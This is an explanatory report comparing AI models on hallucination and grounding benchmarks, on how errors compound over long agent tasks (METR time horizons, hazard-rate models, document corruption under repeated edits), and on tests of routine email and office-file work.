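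Still, classifier mistakes can't easily account for the whole gap between Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro. HHEM flagged only 3.3% of Flash-Lite's summaries, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than that. False alarms would have to be several times as common on Gemini 3 Pro's summaries to explain its result. This could happen if Gemini 3 Pro paraphrases more freely and HHEM wrongly flags paraphrases as invented content.

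Vectara developed FaithJudge, a language model that grades other models' responses for hallucinations, because existing detectors had limitations. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes how it works (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and having a model answer from them). When FaithJudge grades a response to an article, it is given other models' responses to the same article, with the hallucinations already marked by people. These examples show which mistakes the article tends to provoke, and FaithJudge agrees with human judges notably more often than earlier automatic methods do.

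On FaithJudge's 2025 leaderboard, reasoning models don't look worse as a group. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a hallucination rate of 6.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.7% and DeepSeek R1 9.8%, compared with 11.9% for GPT-4.1 and 15.9% for GPT-4o, which answer without reasoning first. This suggests that the reasoning models' poor results under HHEM depend on the articles, the prompt or the grader. It doesn't prove that HHEM was wrong, because FaithJudge uses different source texts and covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries. The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* tested 37 models in Chinese for factual errors and for faithfulness to the context, and GPT-5 (Thinking) came first overall.

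Vectara also has a commercial interest in reporting high hallucination rates, which help sell its hallucination detector and correction tool. Its announcement of the harder test ends by promoting both. But the company has no obvious reason to favor Flash-Lite over Gemini 3 Pro, so the ranking is less suspect than the rates themselves.

### Researched answers with citations

Summarising an article is an easy grounded task because the source is already provided. HalluHard tests something closer to research. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model being tested must cite a source for its factual claims, except in programming.

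Fan and colleagues ran 100 conversations in each of the three citation fields and sampled up to five claims from every response. For each claim, an automatic judge searches the web, opens the cited source (including PDFs), and checks that the source exists exactly as cited and fully supports the claim. In one example that would pass a check for existence alone, a model cites the SimpleQA paper and claims that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper actually requires answers that don't change over time.

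Under this strict standard, a claim in the legal questions fails if its citation has the wrong year or if only part of the claim is supported. A failure rate of 80% therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the statements were false. In programming, where citations are rare, the judge checks for invented packages, functions and arguments, and one of them fails the whole response. The averages below combine claim-level rates for three fields with a response-level rate for programming.

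| Model | Reasoning effort | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | minimal | 85.1% | |
| GPT-5-mini | minimal | 75.9% | |
| GPT-5 | none | 71.8% | |
| GPT-5-thinking | medium | 64.8% | |
| GPT-5.2 | none | 58.8% | |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | medium | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | high | 79.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | high | 65.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | high | 60.0% | 30.2% |

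The rate falls with each step up in model size in both the GPT-5 family and Anthropic's, the opposite of what Vectara's launch results might suggest. However, most of these figures come from models without web search, which had to produce the citations from memory. The figures therefore measure knowledge of the literature at least as much as faithfulness to a source.

The reasoning settings also differ. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5 did little or no reasoning, while GPT-5.2-thinking ran at medium effort, so the fall from 85.1% to 71.8% to 53.8% isn't due to tier alone. Of the 18 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2-thinking, 13 come from the newer version and 5 from reasoning. The three Claude models are easier to compare because they all ran at high effort.

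Hallucination rates were even higher for obscure subjects. GPT-5 hallucinated in 29% of its responses about Python, a widely used programming language, and in 62% of those about Elixir, a much less common one. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked short questions about little-known artworks and papers and about ones they had made up. Models abstained more often on the made-up items and did worse on the real, obscure ones. A few mentions of a subject in the training data may be enough to make a model guess. In *Refusing the Impossible*, by contrast, most models accepted invented software packages, perhaps because package names follow familiar patterns.

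#### What web search fixes

Web search reduced the average error rate by about 16 percentage points for GPT-5.2-thinking and by 30 for Claude Opus 4.5, but the benefit varied widely between fields.

| Field | GPT-5.2-thinking, without search | GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | Opus 4.5, without search | Opus 4.5, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
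| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |

Search didn't help GPT-5.2-thinking with legal questions or Opus 4.5 with programming. The small increases in those two rates may be noise.

The effect of search is clearest on the research questions, where it greatly reduced faulty references but barely changed how often the model misreported its sources. Without search, 28% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims had a faulty reference, meaning that the source didn't exist or the citation was wrong. With search, 6% did. Claims that cited a real source correctly but misreported its content made up 47% of the total without search and 46% with it. These last two figures were calculated by subtracting the faulty-reference rates from the overall error rates.

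For Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives a fall from 45% to 23%. The difference between the models may reflect the sources they chose rather than more careful reading by Opus. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited many more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they retrieved. GPT-5.2-thinking may have chosen better sources and then described them without seeing the full text. Because the link works and the title fits, users would find this type of error only by reading the paper carefully.

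The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked just over 120 claims by hand, and the judge agreed with their consensus on 97% of references and 88% of content. The students agreed with each other on about 93% of both. So the gap between 38% and 30% for the two models with search is not much larger than the uncertainty about what counts as support, but the fall in fake references is far too large for judging errors to explain.

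#### Longer conversations and more reasoning

In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose from the first turn to the third. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their earlier mistakes, since each new response takes the whole conversation as input. On the research questions, models repeated between 4% and 20% of their incorrect first-turn references in later turns, from 10 of 256 for Opus 4.5 to 34 of 166 for GPT-5.2 without reasoning.

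Repetition on this scale can't be the whole explanation. Most wrong references in the first turn never came back, so many of the later errors must have been new. The follow-up questions may have been harder, because the model playing the user had instructions to be specific and to build on what came before. In programming, the error rate fell over the three turns. Those conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and narrow to fixing one function, which leaves less room for invention. The user's next question may therefore matter as much as the length of the conversation. Starting a new conversation still keeps old false citations out of the model's input.

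Reasoning usually lowered error rates, but more reasoning didn't reliably lower them further. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 46% without reasoning, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 45% and 46% at every level. Across all four fields, DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models had about the same error rate, at 77% and 76%.

The rise between low and medium effort for GPT-5.2 is probably noise. When Fan and colleagues ran GLM-4.7 on the legal questions at three randomness settings, its rate varied between 65% and 69% with no trend, so differences of about five points within one field are weak evidence of a real change. The drop from no reasoning to some reasoning is far larger than five points.

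Both models also cited more sources at higher effort. GPT-5.2 went from 647 different references without reasoning to 920 at high effort. HalluHard samples a limited number of claims from each response, so a long answer doesn't automatically get a worse score. But a reader who checks every reference has more work to do, and may find more wrong ones in total even though each is less likely to be wrong.

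### News questions put to public assistants

Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded around 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025, tested public chat products instead of models under laboratory conditions. This is closer to ordinary use, in which people rarely choose a reasoning setting or ask for a citation after every sentence.

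Headlines described this as assistants misrepresenting the news 45% of the time, a figure that covers several kinds of failure, including missing context and opinion presented as fact. Serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or misleading attribution, affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. The 20% is the closest to a hallucination rate, although it also includes outdated information. The 45% is closer to an error rate as this report defines it, and an editor deciding whether to publish an answer would care about all of these failures. The products have changed since the study, so it is better evidence of the relative frequency of these failures than of how often they happen now.

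### Why a higher tier helps more with research than with reading

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports separate scores for the same models on the four parts of Google's FACTS suite: answers grounded in a supplied document, answers found with a search tool, answers from memory, and questions that use images. The figures below are the share of answers that automatic judges accepted in December 2025. Most have a margin of error of about two points.

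| Model | Supplied document | Web search | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 60.0% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 67.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 74.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 61.8% | 74.5% | 29.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 73.2% | 30.6% |

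Gemini 3 Pro beats Gemini 2.5 Flash by 46 points when both answer from memory and by 24 when both can search, but the two are level when they are given a document. The knowledge stored in a larger model, which helped so much on AA-Omniscience, is of little use when the document already contains the answer. It may make the answer worse if the model adds some of that knowledge to it.

Search falls between the other two tasks because, unlike working from a supplied document, it requires the model to choose what to look for, identify poor sources and detect incomplete results. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the search test as covering both retrieving information and synthesising it correctly. Background knowledge of the subject helps with all of this. A model whose training covered a court case can search for it by name, while one whose training didn't must rely on a general query to find it.

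A supplied document doesn't always close the gap between tiers, though. GPT-5 leads GPT-5 mini by 40 points from memory and still leads by 11 with a supplied document, while Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus are about equal in all three columns. Training also affects the results. OpenAI's o3 scored close to GPT-5 on search and slightly higher from memory, but its score with a supplied document was only about half GPT-5's, which a lack of knowledge or search ability doesn't explain.

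The FACTS results cast some doubt on the size of the differences that Vectara found. GPT-5 was among the best models on FACTS at staying within a supplied document, but its hallucination rate on Vectara's articles was above 10%. Gemini 3 Pro tied with Gemini 2.5 Flash on FACTS, but on Vectara's articles it had four times the hallucination rate of the even smaller Flash-Lite. The two tests use different prompts, documents and graders. Google builds both the FACTS tests and the Gemini models, which took the top places in 2025, but its models haven't always led. According to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), GPT-5.2 led on supplied documents in March with 76%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on search with 86%.

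The method of counting errors can also change how models rank. Suppose a cheap model writes five claims per summary and gets 2% of them wrong, while a frontier model writes fifteen and gets 1% wrong. If the mistakes are independent, about 10% of the cheap model's summaries will contain an error, compared with about 14% of the frontier model's. The cheap model would rank first on a test that counts summaries with errors, but second on one that samples claims, as HalluHard does.

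Someone who mostly summarizes reports they already have can reasonably try the cheaper model first and compare a few dozen of its summaries with the originals. The evidence for paying more is stronger for questions that need research. On FACTS search, the higher-tier model did clearly better for Google and OpenAI, and at least as well, within the margin of error, for Anthropic.

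## Tasks with many steps: how small error rates accumulate

Many office tasks take dozens of steps. An agent reconciling a month of invoices has to open each file, read the total, find the matching payment and record it in the right row. One misread total can make the reconciliation wrong, so a low error rate per step can still mean a high error rate per task.

### The simplest model

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened earlier, and a single mistake spoils the job. The probability of getting two steps right is p × p, a third step multiplies this by p again, and after n steps

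probability of success = p^n

| Steps | 99% right per step | 99.9% right per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 60.6% |

If the two columns represented a cheap model and a frontier model, a short test would hardly distinguish them. On 100 single steps, the cheap model would make one mistake on average, and more than a third of the time it would make none. On 50-step jobs, it would fail about 40 times in 100, compared with 5 for the frontier model.

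Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest job that a model can complete at a given success rate s:

number of steps ≈ ln(s)/ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, the cheap model can complete about 69 steps before its chance of success falls to 50%. At 99.9%, the frontier model can complete about 693. It can therefore handle jobs ten times as long at the same success rate, even though the difference between the two models looks tiny on a short benchmark.

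*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tests the formula p^n directly, using more than 10,000 runs on tasks with different numbers of steps. The constant percentage decline it predicts fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task type. In the other eight, success dropped suddenly, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain number of steps. Testing such a model on 20 steps might therefore give no warning of trouble at 40. The type of task affected the decline almost as much as the model did, so a value of p measured on one kind of work may be badly wrong for another.

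### METR's time horizons and the half-life model

It is seldom clear how many steps a real job has. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

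Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR runs the model about eight times on each task and times people on the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so an agent with a four-hour horizon has a predicted success rate of 50% on tasks that take people four hours. The agent may finish those tasks much sooner, and it may still fail some shorter ones. Most of the tasks involve software, so the horizons may not carry over to office work.

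Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves, which is essentially p^n with minutes in place of steps. For every minute of human time in a task, the agent has the same chance of failing, known as a constant hazard rate. Like a radioactive isotope, it then has a half-life h, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

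probability of success = (1/2)^(t/h)

The half-life, h, is the 50% horizon, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. For an 80% chance of success, the task length t is given by t/h = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes and its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to what a constant hazard implies, given how noisy the data were. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a somewhat bigger gap than a constant hazard would produce.

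The half-life model fits Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. On METR's original task suite, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes, or 0.09 times the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5 did better than the half-life model predicts on long tasks and worse on short ones.

### Tasks of the same length aren't equally hard

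One possible explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the probability of success is exp(−(t/λ)^κ). The hazard, which is the rate of failure at a given point in the task, is constant if κ is 1, falls during the task if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model, and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. The estimate for people was about 0.37.

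This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), to stop assuming a constant hazard rate. A κ of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons, which is closer to the 0.09 that METR found for Opus 4.5. Matching that ratio would take a κ of about 0.48. But Hamilton's estimate for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other agents, and Ord says this puzzles him.

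The gap could also arise without any change in the hazard, a possibility Ord raised in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent's hazard is constant within every task, but its half-life is one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half, perhaps because the first group involves an unfamiliar programming language. Across all the tasks, the 50% horizon is about three hours and the 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The hard tasks cause failures even at short lengths, which shortens the 80% horizon, and the easy ones keep the average success rate up at long lengths, which lengthens the 50% horizon. A wider spread of difficulty lowers the ratio further.

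Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves can't show which explanation is right. If the 80% horizon on such a curve is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly the same curve, and so can a mixture of tasks in which the hazard rises. Opus 4.5 is well inside this range, with an 80% horizon that is 9% of its 50% horizon.

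Repeated runs of the same task help show whether the hazard changes as a task goes on. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as to succeed once on an equally hard two-hour task. If the hazard falls over time, the matching single task would be longer than two hours. In Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data, the matching task for frontier models was typically only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the original. This is no evidence of a falling hazard, and for the five frontier models in the original suite it suggests a rising one.

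The evidence for a rising hazard is fragile. Zhao's method assumes, among other things, that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, which can't be checked with the data. On METR's newer suite, the result disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people doing. The difficulty of tasks for agents may also grow faster than the time they take people.

For somebody delegating work, the differences between tasks matter more than whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. An agent with a 50% success rate on four-hour tasks probably completes some of them nearly every time and others hardly ever. A few trials of the actual job will therefore be a better guide to how the agent will do on it than the agent's time horizon.

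### How far to trust the longest horizons

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved from a suite of 170 tasks to one of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 12 hours. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random noise. In March, it also lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%.

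The new suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The human times for the other 26 are estimates. METR also says that the suite has relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do, which makes it hard to tell where their limits lie. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The rapid growth in horizons is better established than the latest values. On the new suite, the 50% horizon has doubled about every 89 days since 2024.

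Routine work usually needs a success rate well above 50% or even 80%, and the curves' estimates at those higher rates are close to guesswork. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 gives 15 seconds. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic curve for another seven, so the data don't favor either. METR's original paper says its dataset is too small to measure horizons with confidence even at a 95% success rate.

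### Repairing mistakes and building on them

The p^n model treats every mistake as permanent, but agents can correct some of their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches and corrects nine in ten of them. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and success over 50 steps rises from 60.5% to 95.1%, the same improvement as making a tenth as many mistakes and correcting none.

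There is some evidence that agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR staff read 63 transcripts of failed runs, about half of them from a 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed, while a newer model was much more likely to adapt. Agents still struggled without clear feedback, which is often missing in office work. For example, a spreadsheet with a wrong total usually looks like a correct one, with nothing like a program crash to reveal the error.

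An agent can also build on a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs hardly any planning or knowledge. A model receives a list that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested seven open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without reasoning first.

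All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models then stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge. Within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3 32B, produced an error-free total less than half the time. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fall that far. Qwen3 32B must have become less accurate as it went on, because a constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would explain the result but not the nearly perfect start.

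To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models still got worse when the history was entirely correct, which suggests that length alone was a problem. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect under the same condition. But accuracy fell as the researchers put more wrong answers into the history, even for the largest models. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that a text full of mistakes makes another mistake a more likely continuation.

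Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, which stayed equally accurate even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues found that the models' reasoning didn't refer to those earlier answers. For models that don't reason first, deleting earlier turns from the input also helped, but asking the model to check its own work didn't fully solve the problem. This is another reason to start a fresh session with corrected figures once an agent starts making mistakes.

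Self-conditioning makes the result worse and harder to repair, but it doesn't lower the success rate under strict scoring, because the job has already failed at the first mistake. In a long report or ledger, one wrong entry may take a minute to fix, while thirty may mean starting again.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could perform in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the p^n formula, these correspond to accuracies of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% per step, differences too small for any ordinary test of single steps to detect. The models date from 2025, and an office agent would normally leave such sums to a spreadsheet or a short program, but the example still shows how tiny differences per step can become large differences over a whole job.

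### Keeping track of a long run

An agent may also lose track of what it has already done. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *HalluWorld*, using recordings of an agent working on software tasks in a terminal, where it types commands and reads the computer's responses. They gave other models the recordings up to a certain point, usually 30,000 to 60,000 characters, and asked 529 questions about them, such as whether a command had succeeded. A program checked the answers against the actual state of the files.

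For the strongest models, remembering earlier values wasn't clearly harder than reading current ones. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 2.8% of questions that depended on earlier parts of the record and 0.9% of questions about the latest information, but o3 was wrong on 5.6% of the questions about earlier parts and 8.6% of those about the latest information. Both did much worse when the record didn't contain the answer, wrongly giving a definite reply 23% of the time. An agent that assumes a file has been saved, with no evidence in the record, may base all its later steps on that assumption.

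In the terminal test, models that reasoned first hallucinated on 6% to 21% of the questions, and the others on 26% to 57%. This comparison isn't fair, because the reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens and the others only 256. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the true difference in ability. The gains were smaller when they varied the reasoning setting within the same model, with accuracy rising from 86% to about 95% for GPT-5.5 and from 79% to 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

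The unequal budgets probably matter most in the chess test, where some questions give a long sequence of moves without showing the board. GPT-5.5 got 85% of these wrong without reasoning and none wrong with it. A model limited to 256 tokens has little room to write down the position as it changes, so the 85% error rate reflects the lack of working space more than memory. Extra space didn't help every model enough, since GPT-5.4 mini still got 75% wrong with reasoning, while the full-size GPT-5.4 got 8% wrong. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, even with only about 50 such questions.

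The terminal test measures how well a model reads another agent's record, which isn't quite the same as keeping track of its own work. In a separate test, models answered questions while navigating a simulated grid of rooms. Reasoning models often hallucinated less, by up to 13 percentage points, when they navigated than when they only read a record of the same route. On memory questions and longer tasks, however, navigating could increase their errors.

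### Documents edited again and again

Mistakes can accumulate even if the agent starts every step in a fresh session, because they remain in the file. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) of Microsoft Research tested this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* with 52 kinds of document, from accounting ledgers to recipes and music notation. Each edit comes with an instruction that reverses it, so a perfect model would end up with the original document. For example, a model splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order.

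A program compares the result with the original and gives a score from 0% to 100%. It ignores harmless changes, such as writing 200 g as 0.2 kg. The main test has ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions, and nobody corrects the document in between.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 30.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.3% | 45.1% |
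| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |

The gap between Anthropic's two models grew from 2 points after one round trip to 7 after ten, roughly in line with the p^n model. The gap between GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 shrank from 5 points to 3. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, were almost level after one round trip, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but ended at 48.3% and 64.1%. A short trial can therefore be misleading about longer tasks even when it measures the early error rate accurately.

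The documents were also less damaged than simple compounding predicts. If GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% of the content on each of ten round trips, only 56% would remain, but its final score was 71.5%. Laban and colleagues found that most round trips left the document nearly intact, while a few lowered its score by 10 points or more. These large losses accounted for over 80% of the total damage for every model.

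GPT-5.4 had such a loss on the first round trip in 14% of runs. If every round trip had carried the same independent risk, 78% of runs would have had at least one such loss by the end, but only 55% did. One likely reason, as with METR's tasks, is that some documents are much riskier than others. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python code almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a score of 98% in only 11 of the 52 kinds of document. Later round trips also repeated earlier edits, so a model that had made an edit without a loss may have been likely to do so again.

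Longer documents made the losses worse. GPT-5.4 finished with 91% on 1,000-token documents and 60% on 10,000-token documents, a gap that had been only 7 points after the first round trip. Removing irrelevant files from the input raised its final score in the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%. Giving it tools to edit files and run code lowered the score slightly, to 68.3%, but Laban and colleagues used a basic harness and expect that a better one might improve results.

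The test involved ten major restructurings and reversals, which few people would request without looking at the file, so its scores don't show how much damage one ordinary edit does. Newer models have also come out since the test, and OpenAI's models had improved from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4 in 16 months. The type of damage may change more slowly than the scores. Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas frontier models more often kept it but introduced errors, and a changed amount in a ledger is much harder to spot than a missing page.

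## Tests of routine office work: email, documents, slides and spreadsheet edits

People often ask AI assistants to file emails by project, add a footer to a brochure or total a column of expenses. Between June and September 2026, researchers published several tests of tasks like these, using simulated mailboxes and ordinary Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. The tasks are smaller than those in AA-Briefcase and MBABench, which require building large deliverables from many files, although some take a person two hours or more.

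### Email and calendar requests

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 206 requests in 16 categories, using a simulated mailbox of 65 messages with a linked calendar, contacts and to-do list. One request is to create a Projects folder with subfolders named Raptor, Dynegy and FERC, then move the matching emails into each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in ten tool calls: four to create the folders, three to search and three to move the messages.

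Most requests get two grades. A program checks specific facts, such as whether a folder exists or the answer contains a certain phrase, and a language model judges the answer and a shortened record of the agent's actions. A request passes if the two grades average at least 0.5 and the agent passes every check marked as critical.

The critical checks matter because an agent can pass the programmed checks without finishing the job. In another request, the agent had to sort automated emails, then important ones, then the remaining unread ones. It passed all six programmed checks, but it created the same three folders twice and ran out of turns after 29 tool calls. Its average was exactly 0.50, and it failed only because it missed a critical check.

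Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest pass rate at 33.5%, GPT-5.4 without reasoning was in the middle at 25.7%, and GPT-5 had the lowest at 20.9%. None of the eight configurations used a small, cheap model, and all the models are older than the September 2026 frontier. Sonnet's lead over the more expensive Opus 4.1 isn't reliable. Each model was run once, and the published overlap implies that Sonnet passed 15 requests that Opus failed, while Opus passed 7 that Sonnet failed.

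Sonnet's tool calls ran without an error 99.7% of the time, but it passed only 69 of 199 requests (35%), so a log without error messages is poor evidence that an agent did what the user wanted. GPT-5 never used a tool in 71 of its failures. Excluding those, it passed 43 of 135 requests (32%), close to Sonnet's rate, although GPT-5 may have attempted the easier requests.

| Kind of request | Number | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.4 with reasoning | GPT-5 |
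|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folders | 9 | 89% | 89% | 44% |
| Mail filters | 10 | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Writing or changing messages | 15 | 73% | 47% | 53% |
| Finding and reading messages | 39 | 36% | 38% | 23% |
| Reading the calendar | 12 | 8% | 25% | 17% |
| Changing the calendar | 12 | 17% | 8% | 8% |
| Coordinating several steps | 17 | 18% | 12% | 12% |

The calendar results look worse than they should because the test software dropped fractions of an hour when it created events. The software also kept showing moved messages in their old folders, which could cause errors when an agent checks its own work.

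Another 54 requests needed a tool or a user's mailbox that the agents didn't have, yet Sonnet passed 48% of these and only 28% of the rest. The model judge was the only grader for 43% of the 54, compared with 13% of the others, so lenient grading may explain the higher pass rate. Singh and colleagues haven't compared the judge's grades with those of human experts. The differences between kinds of request are probably more informative than the overall pass rate, but they rest on few examples.

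### Formatting Word, Excel and PowerPoint files

OfficeEval doesn't need a model judge because it uses questions from China's national computer exam, and a program can apply the exam's marking scheme. In *Mind the Gap* (June 2026), Lv, Zhang and colleagues took 200 practical tasks from the exam. In one task, the agent turns a plain Word document into a two-page brochure with a header image, heading styles, a three-column layout, a watermark and mail-merge labels.

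The program checks 30 properties of the finished brochure. The full set of tasks has 7,118 such checks, each worth a small part of a task's 100 points. For example, a file earns 0.8 points if a particular phrase is in a particular font. A file with several mistakes can still earn most of the points.

Lv and colleagues first had each model write one program to edit the file, with no chance to run it and fix errors. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.3% and Grok-4.1-fast 2.8%. Many of the lost points came from crashes. Opus's programs ran without error on 62% of tasks and Grok's on 2%.

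In a second setting, agents could run their code, repair it and control Microsoft Office directly. GPT-5.5 rose from 36.2% to 68.8% in OpenAI's Codex harness, and Opus 4.7 rose from 36.6% to 53.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The two models had scored about the same when they wrote a single program, so much of the gap between them as agents comes from how well each used its harness. Lv and colleagues didn't run the weaker models as agents, and Grok's 2.8% is weak evidence of how it would do if it could fix its own crashes.

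Codex earned 82% of the points in Excel, 67% in PowerPoint and 57% in Word. Its programs almost always ran, and most of its remaining losses came from exact settings such as style names, colour codes and animation types. In one task, Opus lost points because it built a footer by hand instead of using the built-in "Blank (Three Columns)" footer, which a person would pick from a menu. Such a footer might look fine on the page, so the score understates how usable some of the documents are.

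On 23 of the 200 tasks, Codex scored lower than GPT-5.5 had with a single program, sometimes because a later fix damaged a document that already worked.

The exam's pass mark of 60 is for the whole exam, which also includes multiple-choice questions. Solutions that candidates shared online averaged 95.5%, so nearly full marks are possible. The Chinese instructions explain some of the weaker models' trouble. When everything was translated into English, Qwen3.5-397B's result rose from 3.9% to 12.7%, while Opus 4.7's stayed about the same.

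### Requests from office workers

Colleagues' requests often don't spell out every change, unlike exam questions. For the benchmark in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, published in July, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,715 requests from people who do office work and kept 100 of the longer ones. Typical requests are to put the members of a choir and their competition songs into a spreadsheet, or to fit three screenshots on one A4 page. People took an average of 2.3 hours per task.

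A program first checks whether somebody could use the file at all, for example whether it opens and whether its content is still editable. A file that fails any of these checks scores zero. The others are scored by

score = max(0, points earned − penalties)/maximum points

where each completed requirement earns 1, 3 or 5 points and each piece of damage costs 1, 3 or 5, depending on how hard it would be to repair. Suppose a task has 30 points available. An agent that earns 18 of them but spoils the layout in two places, at 5 points each, scores 8/30, or 27%. Most partial-credit tests would have given it 60%.

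People scored 27.8 out of 100. GLM-5.2 was the best of the five models tested, with 17.9, and Kimi K2.6 was in the middle with 17.0. Qwen3.7-Plus, the cheapest, scored 17.5 at 22 cents per task. GLM-5.2 cost nearly seven times as much, at $1.48 per task, and scored only 0.4 points higher. The test didn't include Claude, GPT or Gemini models.

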